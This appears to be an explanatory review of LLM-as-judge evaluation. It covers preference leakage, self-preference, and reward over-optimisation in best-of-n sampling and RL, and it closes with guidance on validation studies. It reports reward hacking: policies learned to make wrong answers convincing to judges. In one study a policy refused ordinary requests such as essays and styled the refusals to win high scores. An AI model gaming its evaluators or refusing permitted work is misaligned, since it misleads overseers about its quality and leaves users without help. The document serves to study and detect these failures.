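Li and colleagues (ICLR 2026) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Mistral 7B on each set of answers, and did the same with Qwen 2.5 14B. They used versions of Mistral and Qwen that had no instruction training, because that training might already have included another model's answers. GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama then acted as judges, comparing the fine-tuned models' answers on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval.

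For generators *i* and *j*, the preference leakage score is

PLS = ½ × [ (WR(i,i) − AVG(i,j)) / AVG(i,j) + (WR(j,j) − AVG(j,i)) / AVG(j,i) ]

WR(i,j) is the win rate that judge *j* gives to *i*'s student, and AVG(i,j) is the average of both judges' win rates for that student. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4o gave its own Mistral student a win rate of 55.1% against Gemini's student, while Gemini gave GPT-4o's student 36.8%. The average is 45.95%, and GPT-4o's figure is 19.9% above it. Gemini's student received 63.2% from Gemini and 44.9% from GPT-4o, so Gemini's figure is 16.9% above the average for that student. The score is the mean of 19.9% and 16.9%, which is 18.4%.

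Here, a student's win rate rises by 18.3 points when its own generator replaces the other judge, and the score is close to this gain when the students are nearly evenly matched. If both judges are equally biased, each moves the win rate by half of that, about nine points. Both judges read the same answers, so a real difference in quality between the students does not by itself produce a positive score. Random errors don't either, because they pull every win rate towards 50%.

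| Generators and judges | Mistral, Arena-Hard | Mistral, AlpacaEval | Qwen, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 28.7% | 18.4% | 37.1% | 18.6% |
| Llama and Gemini | 13.1% | 19.8% | 25.4% | 18.4% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −1.5% | 1.4% | 1.0% | 2.3% |

All the large scores involve Gemini. This may be because Gemini has a distinctive style, which its students learn and which it scores more highly than the other two judges do. The scores near zero are harder to interpret. They could mean that GPT-4o and Llama did not favour their own students, or that both judges gave high scores to the same traits. In either case, a team that checked GPT-4o's verdict by swapping in Llama would have seen almost no change.

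The score also doesn't show which judge is wrong. If people preferred GPT-4o's Mistral student to Gemini's in 55% of the AlpacaEval comparisons, the whole gap would come from Gemini's error, and if they preferred it in 37%, the whole gap would come from GPT-4o's. Whatever people prefer, at least one of the two judges is off by nine points or more. Li and colleagues had three annotators compare the students on 100 AlpacaEval questions. Measured against the annotators' judgments, Gemini favoured its students most, followed by GPT-4o and then Llama.

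### Closer and more distant relations

Li and colleagues distinguish three ways a judge and a generator can be related. They can be the same model, one can descend from the other, or they can belong to the same family. The researchers measured each relationship with Mistral students, using GPT-4o and Gemini as the starting point.

| Relation between judge and generator | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval | Average |
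|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| Generator descends from judge, same prompts | 17.8% | 20.7% | 19.3% |
| Generator descends from judge, new prompts | 18.3% | 26.3% | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 10.1% | 7.6% | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 3.3% | 2.2% | 2.8% |

In a test of descent, a Mistral student of each judge wrote the training answers for a second Mistral student. The score hardly fell, even though the judge had written none of the second student's training data. The imagined team is in the same situation. If both judges were equally biased, a score of about 20% would mean that GPT-4o gave the new model a 60% win rate when people would have been evenly split.

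In the family tests, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash still wrote the training answers, but other models from their families judged. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro were the judges from the same series, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro were the judges from an earlier one. The low score for the earlier series is consistent with leakage weakening as the two models become less closely related. But the earlier models were also weaker judges, and their noisier verdicts would have lowered the score anyway.

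The training method made a large difference. The average leakage score was 23.6% after supervised fine-tuning and 5.2% after DPO, in which GPT-4o or Gemini only chose the better of two answers for each prompt. Giving an untrained model four of the generator's answers as examples produced no leakage (−2.7%). The low DPO score is reassuring for papers on preference optimisation, but less so given how small their claimed gains are. If the judges are equally biased, a score of 5.2% amounts to two to three points of win rate per judge, and a typical published gain on AlpacaEval or Arena-Hard is two points. On AlpacaEval alone, the DPO score was 2.7%, which could be due to chance.

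Leakage also rose with the share of training answers that came from the related generator, and Li and colleagues found no threshold below which it disappeared. Within each family of student models they tested, the smallest showed the most leakage, which matters because many method papers experiment on small models. Li and colleagues suggest that small models learn repeated surface features, such as format, more readily than deeper ones.

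### Why leakage is hard to detect

A team can check whether its judge wrote one of the answers it is grading. To rule out leakage, the team would also need to know where its training data came from, and where the models that produced that data got theirs. Most developers don't disclose the sources of their training data.

Judges cannot reliably identify their own students' answers when asked. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that models could often distinguish their own text from other text. When they fine-tuned models to change this ability, self-preference rose and fell with it. Li and colleagues therefore asked their three judges to identify their students' answers. The judges were right between 30% and 53% of the time, about as often as guessing or worse. But BERT, a much smaller language model that Li and colleagues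 trained for this task, identified which of three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time. The answers therefore carried clear traces of their origin, and a judge could respond to those traces without being able to name the source.

To find out which features of the answers affected the leakage score, Li and colleagues had a third model, Qwen3 8B, rewrite them without changing their meaning. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when the rewriting removed distinctive style, to 9.8% when it removed formatting, and to 11.2% when it removed characteristic wording. For Llama and Gemini, the score started at 18.8% and never fell below 14.5%. Surface features therefore explain part of the effect. They may explain less than the full drop in scores, because passing every answer through the same model could also have erased other differences.

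The researchers then tried to correct the bias using comparisons labelled by people. They measured how often GPT-4 wrongly chose the answer it was expected to favour, minus how often it wrongly chose the other. Before correction, this gap was 17.8 points. Warning the judge to be impartial did not reduce it (18.3), and step-by-step reasoning reduced it only to 15.6. The best method, which estimated the bias from similar labelled examples and subtracted it, reduced the gap to 7.3. According to the paper's appendix, each pair set GPT-4's own answer against one from a student, so the test may have measured self-preference instead of leakage.

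Evidence from public leaderboards is thin. AlpacaEval ranked three Vicuna models an average of 1.33 places higher than Chatbot Arena did, and ranked the judge itself one place higher. Differences this small could have many causes.

### Self-preference and merit

In *Self-Preference of AI Judges*, published in September 2026, Arena reported that LLM judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than people do. If people preferred a model's responses in 40% of comparisons, the same model acting as a judge with that bias would prefer them in 68%.

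Part of such a gap can arise without favouritism. Voters often declare ties, so a judge that always picks a winner will choose every model, including itself, more often than voters do. Judges may also share preferences that voters don't, which would help explain why voters often disagreed with Arena's twelve judges even when all twelve chose the same answer. If voters choose a model's answers 40% of the time, the other eleven judges 60%, and the model itself 68%, only eight points of the 28-point gap are specific to the model judging itself.

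A judge may also prefer its own answer because that answer is correct. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had eleven open models judge their own answers against those of seven other models, on mathematics problems, exam questions and programming tasks with checkable answers. The models that solved more problems chose their own answers more often, and they were usually right to. When exactly one of the two answers to a mathematics problem was correct and Qwen2.5-72B chose its own, it was right 96.6% of the time. For the best models on the other two tasks, the share was between 81% and 89%.

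When the same model's answer was wrong and the other model's was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% of the time on the exam questions. The two findings are compatible because a strong model is seldom the one that is wrong. But choosing its own wrong answer 86% of the time in mathematics means its specificity there is at most 14%, so J cannot exceed 0.14 even if the judge always recognises its own correct answers. Its verdicts therefore add little information beyond the fact that its own answer is usually the right one.

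A model can favour its own answers without recognising them as its own. An Effective Altruism Forum discussion of Panickssery's study gives the example of a model that grades a multiple-choice answer by working out the answer itself and comparing the two. If the answer came from another copy of the same model and is wrong, the judge will probably make the same mistake and mark it correct.

A judge can also appear to favor its own answers because the questions are hard. If it can't solve a problem, it may be unable to tell two answers apart, and if it guesses, it will choose its own wrong answer half the time. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* They took comparisons in which the judge's own answer was worse than its opponent's, and replaced it with another model's answer that was also worse than that opponent's. Self-preference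 is how much more likely the judge is to choose the inferior answer when that answer is its own.

The smallest judge tested, with half a billion parameters, gave its own inferior answers on AlpacaEval a probability of 49.8% and other models' inferior answers 50.0%. Without that comparison, the 49.8% would look like strong self-preference. Llama 3.3 70B gave its own wrong exam answers 65.4% and other models' wrong answers about 42%, a bias of 23 points toward its own. GPT-4 favored its own inferior news summaries less than other models' inferior summaries, by 18 to 23 points.

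Roytburg and colleagues applied the control to reproductions of four earlier studies, covering 37,448 comparisons. Only 51% of the earlier findings remained statistically significant, and 89.6% of the measured self-preference also appeared when the judge was grading someone else's answer. The second figure can understate a particular judge's bias because it includes many weak models that were close to guessing. Larger models, which researchers prefer to use as judges, tended to keep more of their bias under the control.

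The control may also remove too much, because it would subtract family preference along with the guessing if some of the substitute answers came from the judge's own family. For open-ended tasks, other language models decided which answer was worse. Chen and colleagues found that longer reasoning before the verdict made judges less likely to choose their own wrong answers. In this study, with the control in place, the benefit was inconsistent, and some Qwen models became more biased.

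Other recent tests have found little favouritism. Guey and Bougault had four models revise text to meet verifiable instructions and found weak or no self-preference (*Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, 2026). Garg found that judges favoured stories from their own model family only slightly (*Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, 2026). A judge can also favour a competitor's models, as GPT-6 Luna did when it overrated Anthropic's in Han and Kim's study. A judge's relation to a model it grades is a reason to check whether its errors differ between models, but an unrelated judge's errors can differ too.

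### When the judge is part of the system

Researchers in information retrieval, the study of search engines, worry about a related circularity. Suppose a search engine fetches 100 documents and a language model sorts them by relevance. If researchers then use the same model to label which documents are relevant, the engine will look almost perfect, because the ranking and the labels come from the same judgments. No engine can score higher than one that copies the judge, and a better engine would lose marks if it ranked first a useful document that the model wrongly considers irrelevant.

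The same thing happens when a language-model system uses the evaluation judge to select its answers. Suppose a system writes four answers to each prompt, uses GPT-4o to pick the best, and competes against a baseline that writes one answer of the same average quality. If GPT-4o is also the evaluation judge and scores answers consistently, its favorite of the five answers will be one of the system's four in 80% of cases, giving the system an 80% win rate. The selected answers really are better if GPT-4o is a good judge, but the win rate would be 80% even if its preferences had nothing to do with usefulness.

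This problem can occur without self-preference or a shared family style, even if GPT-4o wrote none of the answers. It also occurs when a judge filters one arm's training data, although the student learns the judge's preferences only imperfectly. Training directly against the judge teaches the student those preferences more fully.

### Separating bias from merit

To separate bias from merit, researchers need a reference standard that does not come from the judge or related models. They also need to account for judges that rate every model generously or harshly. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, point out that earlier researchers often mistook real differences in quality for bias, or assumed that people and language models distribute their ratings in the same way. Their statistical method uses human annotations to account for quality, then estimates how much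 a judge adds to the scores of its own answers and those of other models in its family. They applied it to nine judges and more than 5,000 pairs of prompts and answers.

A method paper needs two comparisons. Grading both arms with the reference standard, as Crayton did, shows how much the related judge distorts the reported gain. Having unrelated judges grade the same answers shows whether the relation is a likely cause. If the related judge reports an eight-point gain while people and unrelated judges both find one point, leakage is a good explanation. If the unrelated judges also report eight points while people find one, the error probably comes from a bias that the judges share, and replacing the judge won't fix it.

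The most direct test would be for the imagined team to repeat its recipe with an open model that has no link to GPT-4o, train a new student and have GPT-4o grade it. If the gain fell from eight points to one, that would not prove leakage by itself, because the first open model may have written better training answers. Human labels on both students' answers would show which explanation is right. If people also see a seven-point drop, the first student was better, but if they rate the two students equally, GPT-4o was favoring answers that resemble its own.

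## Training against a judge

Training a model for a judge's approval makes the model more likely to give answers that the judge scores highly, including by mistake. This happens even if the judge is unrelated to the model. Researchers call it over-optimisation when the judge's score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. A paper on a new training method is at risk of this if it uses the same judge for training and for the reported score, or two different judges that make the same mistakes.

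### Selecting answers by score

The simplest way to optimise against a judge is best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes *n* answers to a prompt and the judge picks one. The model's parameters don't change, so the effect is easy to calculate.

Suppose a model answers 30% of questions correctly, and the judge passes 90% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the judge passes 27 correct ones and 28 wrong ones, a pass rate of 55%. Now suppose the model writes eight independent answers to each question and submits a random one of those that pass. At least one passes 99.8% of the time, but only 27 in every 55 passing answers are correct, so about 49% of the submitted answers are correct.

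Selection raised accuracy by 19 points, but it raised the judge's pass rate by 45 points. The judge is the same as before, but its error rates on the submitted answers are very different because it has already passed nearly all of them, right or wrong. On this arm, its specificity has fallen from 60% and its J from 0.5, both to almost zero. If a team used the judge's old error rates to correct the new pass rate, it would estimate the model's accuracy at 120%.

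In practice, a model's answers to the same question are not independent. If a model can't solve a problem, all of its attempts may be wrong, and the judge then picks the most convincing wrong answer. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured this on 120 programming problems. A small model, Qwen3 1.7B, wrote 16 programs for each problem and judged them itself, while hidden tests checked whether they worked. With one program per problem, the share that the judge passed was 20 percentage points higher than the share that worked. When the judge chose from 16, the gap grew to 59 points, while the share of chosen programs that worked rose only from 27% to 29%.

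Judges that give a graded score have the same problem. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, consider a score that equals true quality plus an independent random error. If both are normally distributed and measured from their averages, the expected quality of an answer with score *s* is

E(quality | s) = s × Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(error)]

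If the judge's errors vary as much as the quality of the answers, then on average half of any lead in score is error. The highest-scoring of 16 answers would on average score 2.5 standard deviations of quality above a typical answer, but would be only 1.25 standard deviations better. In this model, choosing from more answers still raises quality, but always by less than it raises the score.

Quality falls only if the judge's errors get worse as answers become more unusual. Gao and colleagues point out that length bias can work this way. A reward model trained only on cases where longer answers are better will keep rewarding length after the extra text stops helping.

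### Gold and proxy reward models

Measuring over-optimisation takes a very large number of human labels, so Gao and colleagues replaced the human labellers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model, and treated its judgements as correct. They used its labels on 100,000 pairs of answers to train smaller proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the proxies and checked the results with the gold model.

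They measured how far each policy had moved from its starting point by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over the new policy's answers, of the logarithm of how much more probable each answer is under the new policy than under the old one. For best-of-n sampling it is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold scores followed these curves:

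Best-of-n: R(d) = d × (α − β × d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d × (α − β × log d)

R is the improvement in the gold score, α is the initial benefit of optimising against the proxy, and β is how quickly that benefit wears off. On the best-of-n curve, the gold score peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Best-of-n moves a policy slowly, and *d* reaches only about 1.4 for 16 answers and 2.4 for 1,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000.

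Training against an imperfect judge improved the policy at first. Larger proxies and proxies trained on more data led to higher peak gold scores, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

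A common safeguard in reinforcement learning is to penalise the policy for moving away from its starting point. In these experiments, the penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance from that point but not the gold score, so it acted much like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

The proxy's score alone can't show where the gold score peaks, because the proxy's score keeps rising after the gold score starts to fall. If a paper reports only the training judge's score, readers can't tell whether the policy is before or past the peak.

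The study's main limitation is that it used another model as the ground truth. This gold reward model was trained on human labels and had errors of its own, so a policy that exploited those errors would have appeared to improve. Gao and colleagues acknowledged this, and also warned that the curves might no longer hold once models could actively manipulate a judge, which they thought their own models were too weak to do.

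### A high score for refusing

A later experiment with the same design produced a policy that misled the reference judge, whose scores stood in for the truth. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI that reasons before it answers, as the reference judge. This judge scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller Qwen3 models, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to imitate those scores.

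Some of these judges learned to output a score immediately. Others learned to reason first, by imitating gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning and then being rewarded for matching its scores. All of them served as training judges for three policies: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B. In each of up to 1,200 training steps, a policy wrote eight answers per prompt, and the training made answers that scored above the average of the eight more likely and the rest less likely. During training, gpt-oss-120b graded the policies on 1,000 other prompts.

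Before using the judges for training, the researchers measured each judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b on 738 ordinary answers. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as Cohen's kappa does but counts large differences in scores as greater disagreements than small ones. The 14B judge without reasoning scored 87.8 and the 8B judge with reasoning 89.3, where 100 is perfect agreement, so both would probably have passed a validation study.

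Both kinds of judge ended up giving their policies nearly the highest possible score, but gpt-oss-120b scored the two groups of policies very differently. Its scores for policies trained with non-reasoning judges rose for a while and then fell, as in Gao's study. Larger judges delayed the fall but didn't prevent it. The scores for policies trained with reasoning judges kept rising, and rose much faster after about 700 to 1,000 steps.

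| Training judge | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-120b's scores late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with a written rubric for each prompt | 89.7 | Fell |
| 8B, reasoning, never shown gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 86.0 | Fell |
| 4B, reasoning, trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 85.9 | Very high |
| 8B, reasoning, trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 89.3 | Very high |

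Agreement on ordinary answers poorly predicted the results of training. Training against the judge with the highest agreement led to a policy that gpt-oss-120b scored poorly, while training against the judge with the lowest agreement led to one that it scored very highly.

The answers show that the last two rows are not the successes they appear to be. Liu and colleagues inspected more than 100 answers from the Llama policy trained with the 4B judge and found that the policy had stopped doing what users asked. For example, it declined to write a short essay on habits that lead to success. It had also learned to present its refusals in a way that earned high scores from gpt-oss-120b. The researchers tried to counter this behaviour by rewriting the judge's instructions several times, but failed.

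They then tested the same policy on the second version of Arena-Hard. Unlike the training set-up, this benchmark compares pairs of answers. Its prompts are also different, and its judge, GPT-4.1, played no part in the training. On the creative-writing prompts, the policy scored 89.6% against a baseline of Gemini 2.0 Flash. Among the models compared, only OpenAI's o3 scored higher (92.4%). DeepSeek-R1 scored 89.2% and Gemini 2.5 scored 85.2%.

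A method paper that reported only this benchmark would have claimed a large gain in utility. Its results table would have shown a small open model writing better than some of the best commercial models of 2025, according to a judge that was not used to train it. The first premise of its argument would have been true, since GPT-4.1 did judge the policy's answers to be better. But those answers would have been useless to people who asked for a story or a poem.

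The usual precaution of evaluating with a different judge would have worked for the non-reasoning training judges, since gpt-oss-120b's scores revealed the problem, but it failed for the reasoning judges. One plausible explanation is that the small judges acquired some of gpt-oss-120b's weaknesses along with its reasoning, so a policy that learned to exploit a small judge could exploit the large one too. GPT-4.1 also comes from OpenAI, and Liu and colleagues did not report whether a judge from another company would have been misled.

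The Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 policies did not reach the same level on Arena-Hard, and the Llama policy scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's harder technical prompts. But in a smaller experiment with a training judge that compared pairs of answers, another Llama policy also learned to mislead the judge. It scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the hard prompts, close to o3 on both. These scores already include the benchmark's correction for style.

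Many method papers use far fewer training steps than this study, or train on a fixed set of preferences, so their models may not behave in the same way. This failure was also easy to spot, because reading a handful of the answers would have shown that they were refusals. Detecting subtler errors requires an answer key or an expert reader.

### Mistakes that other judges share

Zhou looked for less obvious errors by comparing the judge's pass rate with the policy's real accuracy during training, using an answer key that neither the policy nor the judge ever saw. Zhou calls this method a hidden-anchor audit, with the answer key as the anchor.

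In the main experiment, Qwen3 4B wrote four answers to each of 128 grade-school mathematics questions and judged them itself without an answer key. It then trained with DPO to prefer the answers it had passed to those it had rejected. After two rounds, Zhou tested it on 1,319 new questions. The share of answers the judge passed had risen from 72% to 94%, averaged over three runs, while the share of correct answers had stayed at about 20%.

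The number of wrong answers had hardly changed, but the judge now passed far more of them. The newly passed answers were cleanly laid out but had mistakes in the arithmetic. They were also shorter on average than before, so length bias can't explain the result. As a control, Zhou repeated the training with the answer key in place of the judge. Accuracy rose by three points, and the gap between pass rate and accuracy stayed almost the same. The inflated score therefore came from training on the judge's verdicts, not from DPO.

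Zhou also gave the answers to judges that had not taken part in the training. The table shows the run with the mildest effect.

| Judge | Wrong answers passed, before and after training | J, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (the training judge) | 65% → 91% | 0.31 → 0.06 |
| Qwen3 14B | 57% → 77% | 0.38 → 0.17 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% → 92% | 0.21 → 0.05 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% → 57% | 0.27 → 0.08 |
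| Qwen3 4B, Gemma and Llama, all must pass | 44% → 55% | 0.31 → 0.09 |

Every judge passed more wrong answers after training, including those from other companies. Under the pass-rate formula, these figures imply that an evaluation with Gemma would have shown a gain of about 12 points, and one with Llama about 5, for a model that was no more accurate. Even the false gain with Llama would have exceeded the two-point improvements common in method papers.

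Preference leakage can't easily account for this, because neither Gemma nor Llama supplied any of the training signal. Zhou's explanation is that a judge without an answer key rates how plausible an answer looks, and that different models judge similar things plausible. A policy that learns to make its mistakes more plausible to one judge therefore makes them more plausible to the others.

Using a panel as the training judge did not solve the problem. When Zhou rewarded only answers that all three judges passed, the share of wrong answers that got past the whole panel rose from 41% to 73%. This training also made wrong answers more convincing to Qwen3 14B, a judge outside the panel, which went from passing 56% of them to passing 85%.

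The size of the effect depends on how often the policy is wrong, because a pass rate can't exceed 100% and so can't overstate accuracy by more than the share of wrong answers. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer without showing any reasoning. When the same model could reason first, its accuracy was 84% before training and the gap after training was only 9 points. On TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions, the model was right 89% of the time and the judge slightly underestimated its accuracy.

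The outcome also varied between runs. When Gemma 3 12B served as both policy and judge, its pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs and did not rise in the other two. These experiments show that the failure can happen and be severe, mainly when a policy is working near the limit of its ability, but they don't measure how common it is in published work.

### Answering before judging

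Zhou removed most of the false passes by having the judge write down its own answer before using the candidate's, then pass the candidate only if the two matched. On 128 questions, this reduced the share of wrong answers that Qwen3 4B passed to 1.2%. Telling the judge to recalculate the answer when it could already see the candidate's solution left the rate at 71.9%.

The model could solve these problems, since it gave the correct answer 97% of the time when it had to commit to its own answer first. Seeing a finished solution seems to have drawn it towards agreement. If the judge's answer is independent of the candidate's, it can pass a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so its false passes can't be more common than its own errors. Three further runs used a version of the judge that never saw the candidate's solution as the training reward, and it passed none of the roughly 380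 wrong answers. The policy did not become more accurate, but its score no longer showed a false improvement.

The method depends on the judge being able to do the task. In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026), Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 96 candidate solutions to a small programming task over twelve rounds. The two highest-scoring solutions in each round became the starting point for the next. Half of the score came from visible tests and half from a judge, Claude Opus 4.8, which used the default prompt of a popular evaluation package. Hidden tests measured whether the programs worked.

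On one task, 90 of the 96 candidates scored highly but failed the hidden tests, and 93 did in a repeat run. When the judge had to commit to its own solution first, these false successes fell to zero in both runs. On another task, the judge's own solution was wrong, and committing to it first raised the number of false successes from 37 to 50 in one run and from 41 to 75 in the other. In the second run, the final programs were exactly as accurate on the hidden tests as the judge's faulty solution.

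These results come from two tasks, because the other two were so easy for Sonnet that there was nothing to exploit. As a quick check, Gozel suggests having the judge attempt the tasks itself before anyone relies on its verdicts. Opus solved the first task in one of three attempts. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and cheaper model, solved it every time, and with Haiku as the judge only 4 of 96 candidates were false successes, even under the default prompt. How well a judge resists optimisation therefore depends on the task as well as on the judge's general ability.

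Few evaluations make the judge commit to an answer first. Gozel examined 24 default judge set-ups from eight widely used evaluation packages and found none that did. The method also cannot be used for many benchmark prompts, such as requests for a poem or advice, because they have no single correct answer to match. Zhou leaves extending it to such tasks for future work.

### Predicting which flaws training will find

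A judge may have many flaws that a particular policy never exploits. A November 2026 study, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested whether researchers can tell in advance which one a policy will find first. Training can reinforce a bad kind of answer only if the policy sometimes produces it and the judge sometimes rewards it. The researchers therefore multiplied the two rates to get what they call exposure:

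exposure = N × (rate at which the policy produces the answer) × (rate at which the judge passes it)

*N* is the number of answers per training step, which was 256. Suppose the policy produces one kind of empty answer 2% of the time and the judge passes it 60% of the time. That kind earns about three rewards per step. A second kind, which the policy produces only 0.4% of the time and the judge passes 90% of the time, earns fewer than one. The first kind should dominate the policy's answers sooner, even though the judge is more likely to pass any given answer of the second kind.

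Lyu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems, using each of seven judges in turn to compare its answers with the correct ones. They tracked 14 known kinds of answer that some judges pass even though they contain no solution. The policy wrote such answers on its own only 19 times in about 175,000 responses, so the researchers first added them to its fine-tuning data in controlled amounts.

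In 12 of the 36 main runs, the policy learned to exploit a flaw. The kind of answer with the highest exposure spread first in all 12. The judge's error rate alone predicted that kind of answer in six of these runs, and the policy's starting habits alone predicted it in two. In six further runs, the researchers planted only two flaws, chosen so that exposure disagreed with one of the simpler predictions. They recorded their forecast before training, and the prediction from exposure was correct in all six runs.

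A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was also a poor guide to whether the policy would exploit it. Lyu and colleagues compared a judge that was 97.9% accurate with the model it was fine-tuned from, which was 93.3% accurate. On hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original model in only one. Fine-tuning had made the judge more accurate on ordinary answers but more likely to pass some of the empty answers.

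The policy exploited the judge only on hard problems. The training method rewards an answer according to how far its score exceeds those of the other seven answers to the same prompt. On an easy problem most answers pass, so a false pass gets little reward. On a hard problem a false pass may be the only pass in the group, so training moves the policy strongly towards it. In Zhou's experiments, inflation was also largest where the policy was usually wrong.

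These forecasts cover only flaws that are already known, and only the first one to spread. In several runs, another flaw that the judge passed more often later replaced the first. The evidence comes from one small policy and deliberately planted flaws. In three control runs without planting, the policy exploited none of these flaws within 300 steps, even with the most vulnerable judge. Newer judges may also have fewer of these weaknesses. Qwen3.8 27B, released in 2026, passed one of the 14 kinds of answer 1.5% of the time and the others almost never.

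### When human votes rise too

Training on a judge can also produce models that people prefer. In October 2026, Arena reported a method for training image generators that combines two rewards. One is learned from five million human votes on its site, and the other is based on explicit criteria. The method took FLUX.2-dev, an open model, to second place on Arena's live text-to-image ranking. Another model, Ideogram 4, moved ahead of every open-source model on the public list.

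This is much better evidence than a rise in the training judge's own score, because new voters made the comparisons and would not have rewarded images that merely exploited a quirk of the reward model. As with AutoEval, though, the reward model was trained on votes from the same kind of people, so the ranking can't reveal faults that they overlook.

In November, Arena reported on AI agents that judge an application by operating its interface, as a person would, and observing what happens. Reinforcement learning with the agent's verdict as the only reward raised a model's score by 50 points on Arena's scale, equivalent to winning about 57% of comparisons against a model with its earlier score. Using the same kind of judge to guide generation, without training, raised another performance measure from 55.4% to 75.5%.

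A judge of this kind has an advantage over one that only reads the code, because a button that does nothing fails however convincing the code looks. This removes one of the easiest ways for a policy to gain approval without doing the task. Both results come from Arena's tests of its own methods, and neither rules out some over-optimisation. A rise in human votes shows that, to voters, the real improvement outweighed any damage.

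A reward model can also go out of date. Arena found that its text reward model predicted votes 8–10% more accurately than judges such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but that users' preferences kept changing. Retraining the reward model on new votes keeps it current and should also limit over-optimisation, because the new labels cover the kinds of answer the policy has recently learned to give. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same amount of reinforcement learning into *k* rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds β × d × log *k* to the final gold score, or about 1.4 × β × d for four rounds.

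## What a validation study has to show

Training changes a model's answers, and a judge that graded the old answers accurately may misgrade the new ones. A team that relies on a judge's score therefore has to check the judge on the answers used to compute that score. How much checking is needed depends on what the paper claims.

| Claim | What supports it | What can still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| This judge prefers the new model | Both models answer the same prompts, the judge compares them in both orders, and the difference has a confidence interval | Another judge, or people, might prefer the baseline |
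| People prefer it | People who don't know which model wrote each answer compare a random sample from both trained models. A judge can extend the sample if the team has measured its errors on each model | The labellers may differ from the users, or may like answers that are wrong |
| It is more useful | The new model does better on correct answers, hidden tests, finished tasks or expert ratings that had no influence on training | The tasks may leave out much of what users need |

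If a team claims only that a particular judge rates its model higher, it needs no human labels. Adding a judge from another company broadens the claim, but it is still a claim about judges. To claim that people prefer the model, or that it is more useful, the team needs a reference standard and a plan for using that standard.

### Which answers to label, and when

The labelled answers should come from both the baseline and the new model after training has finished. Labels on the baseline's answers can't replace labels on the new model's. In Fiedler's biology comparison, using borrowed error rates turned a small lead into a large deficit. Both models should also answer the same randomly chosen prompts, so that neither gets an easier set.

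Labellers should not know which model wrote an answer, because someone who hopes the new method works may read its answers more generously. They should not see the judge's verdict either, since it could sway them to agree with it. Hiding the model's name may not be enough if one model writes in headed lists and the other in paragraphs. The team can test this by asking labellers afterwards to guess which model wrote each answer.

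The team also has to keep these answers separate from any it used to write or adjust the judge's instructions. Arawjo (2026) warns in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* that even reading a few disagreements and tweaking the prompt fits the judge to those items, which makes its errors look smaller than they are.

The team can use the labels to report the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model, with an interval around each, instead of a single accuracy figure for both models.

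If the new method trains against a judge, one check at the end can't show when over-optimisation began. Labels from the start, middle and end of training show roughly when it began and whether the team could have released a better model by stopping earlier.

The study also needs at least one measure that the training judge had no access to, such as the hidden answer key in Zhou's audit. A different judge is a weaker choice because it may share the training judge's mistakes. The measure loses its value if the team uses it to choose between training runs, because the chosen run's score will then partly reflect luck.

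### Enough bad answers in the sample

High agreement means little when nearly all the labelled answers are good. Naboulsi (2026) ran into this problem in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, a preregistered study of whether post-training makes models invent references. Twelve open models answered 900 questions under four prompts. A program looked up each citation in scholarly and legal databases, and an LLM judge with web search checked those that the databases had not confirmed.

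Before using this pipeline at scale, Naboulsi required it to agree with hand-checked labels at least 90% of the time. It agreed on 96% of 50 citations, whereas the database program alone agreed on 46%. But 44 of the 50 citations were real, so a judge that always answered "real" would have scored 88%. The pipeline beat that score by only four citations, too few to rule out chance (p = 0.125). These figures imply that it caught four of the six fabrications, which is compatible with a true detection rate from about 30% to 90%.

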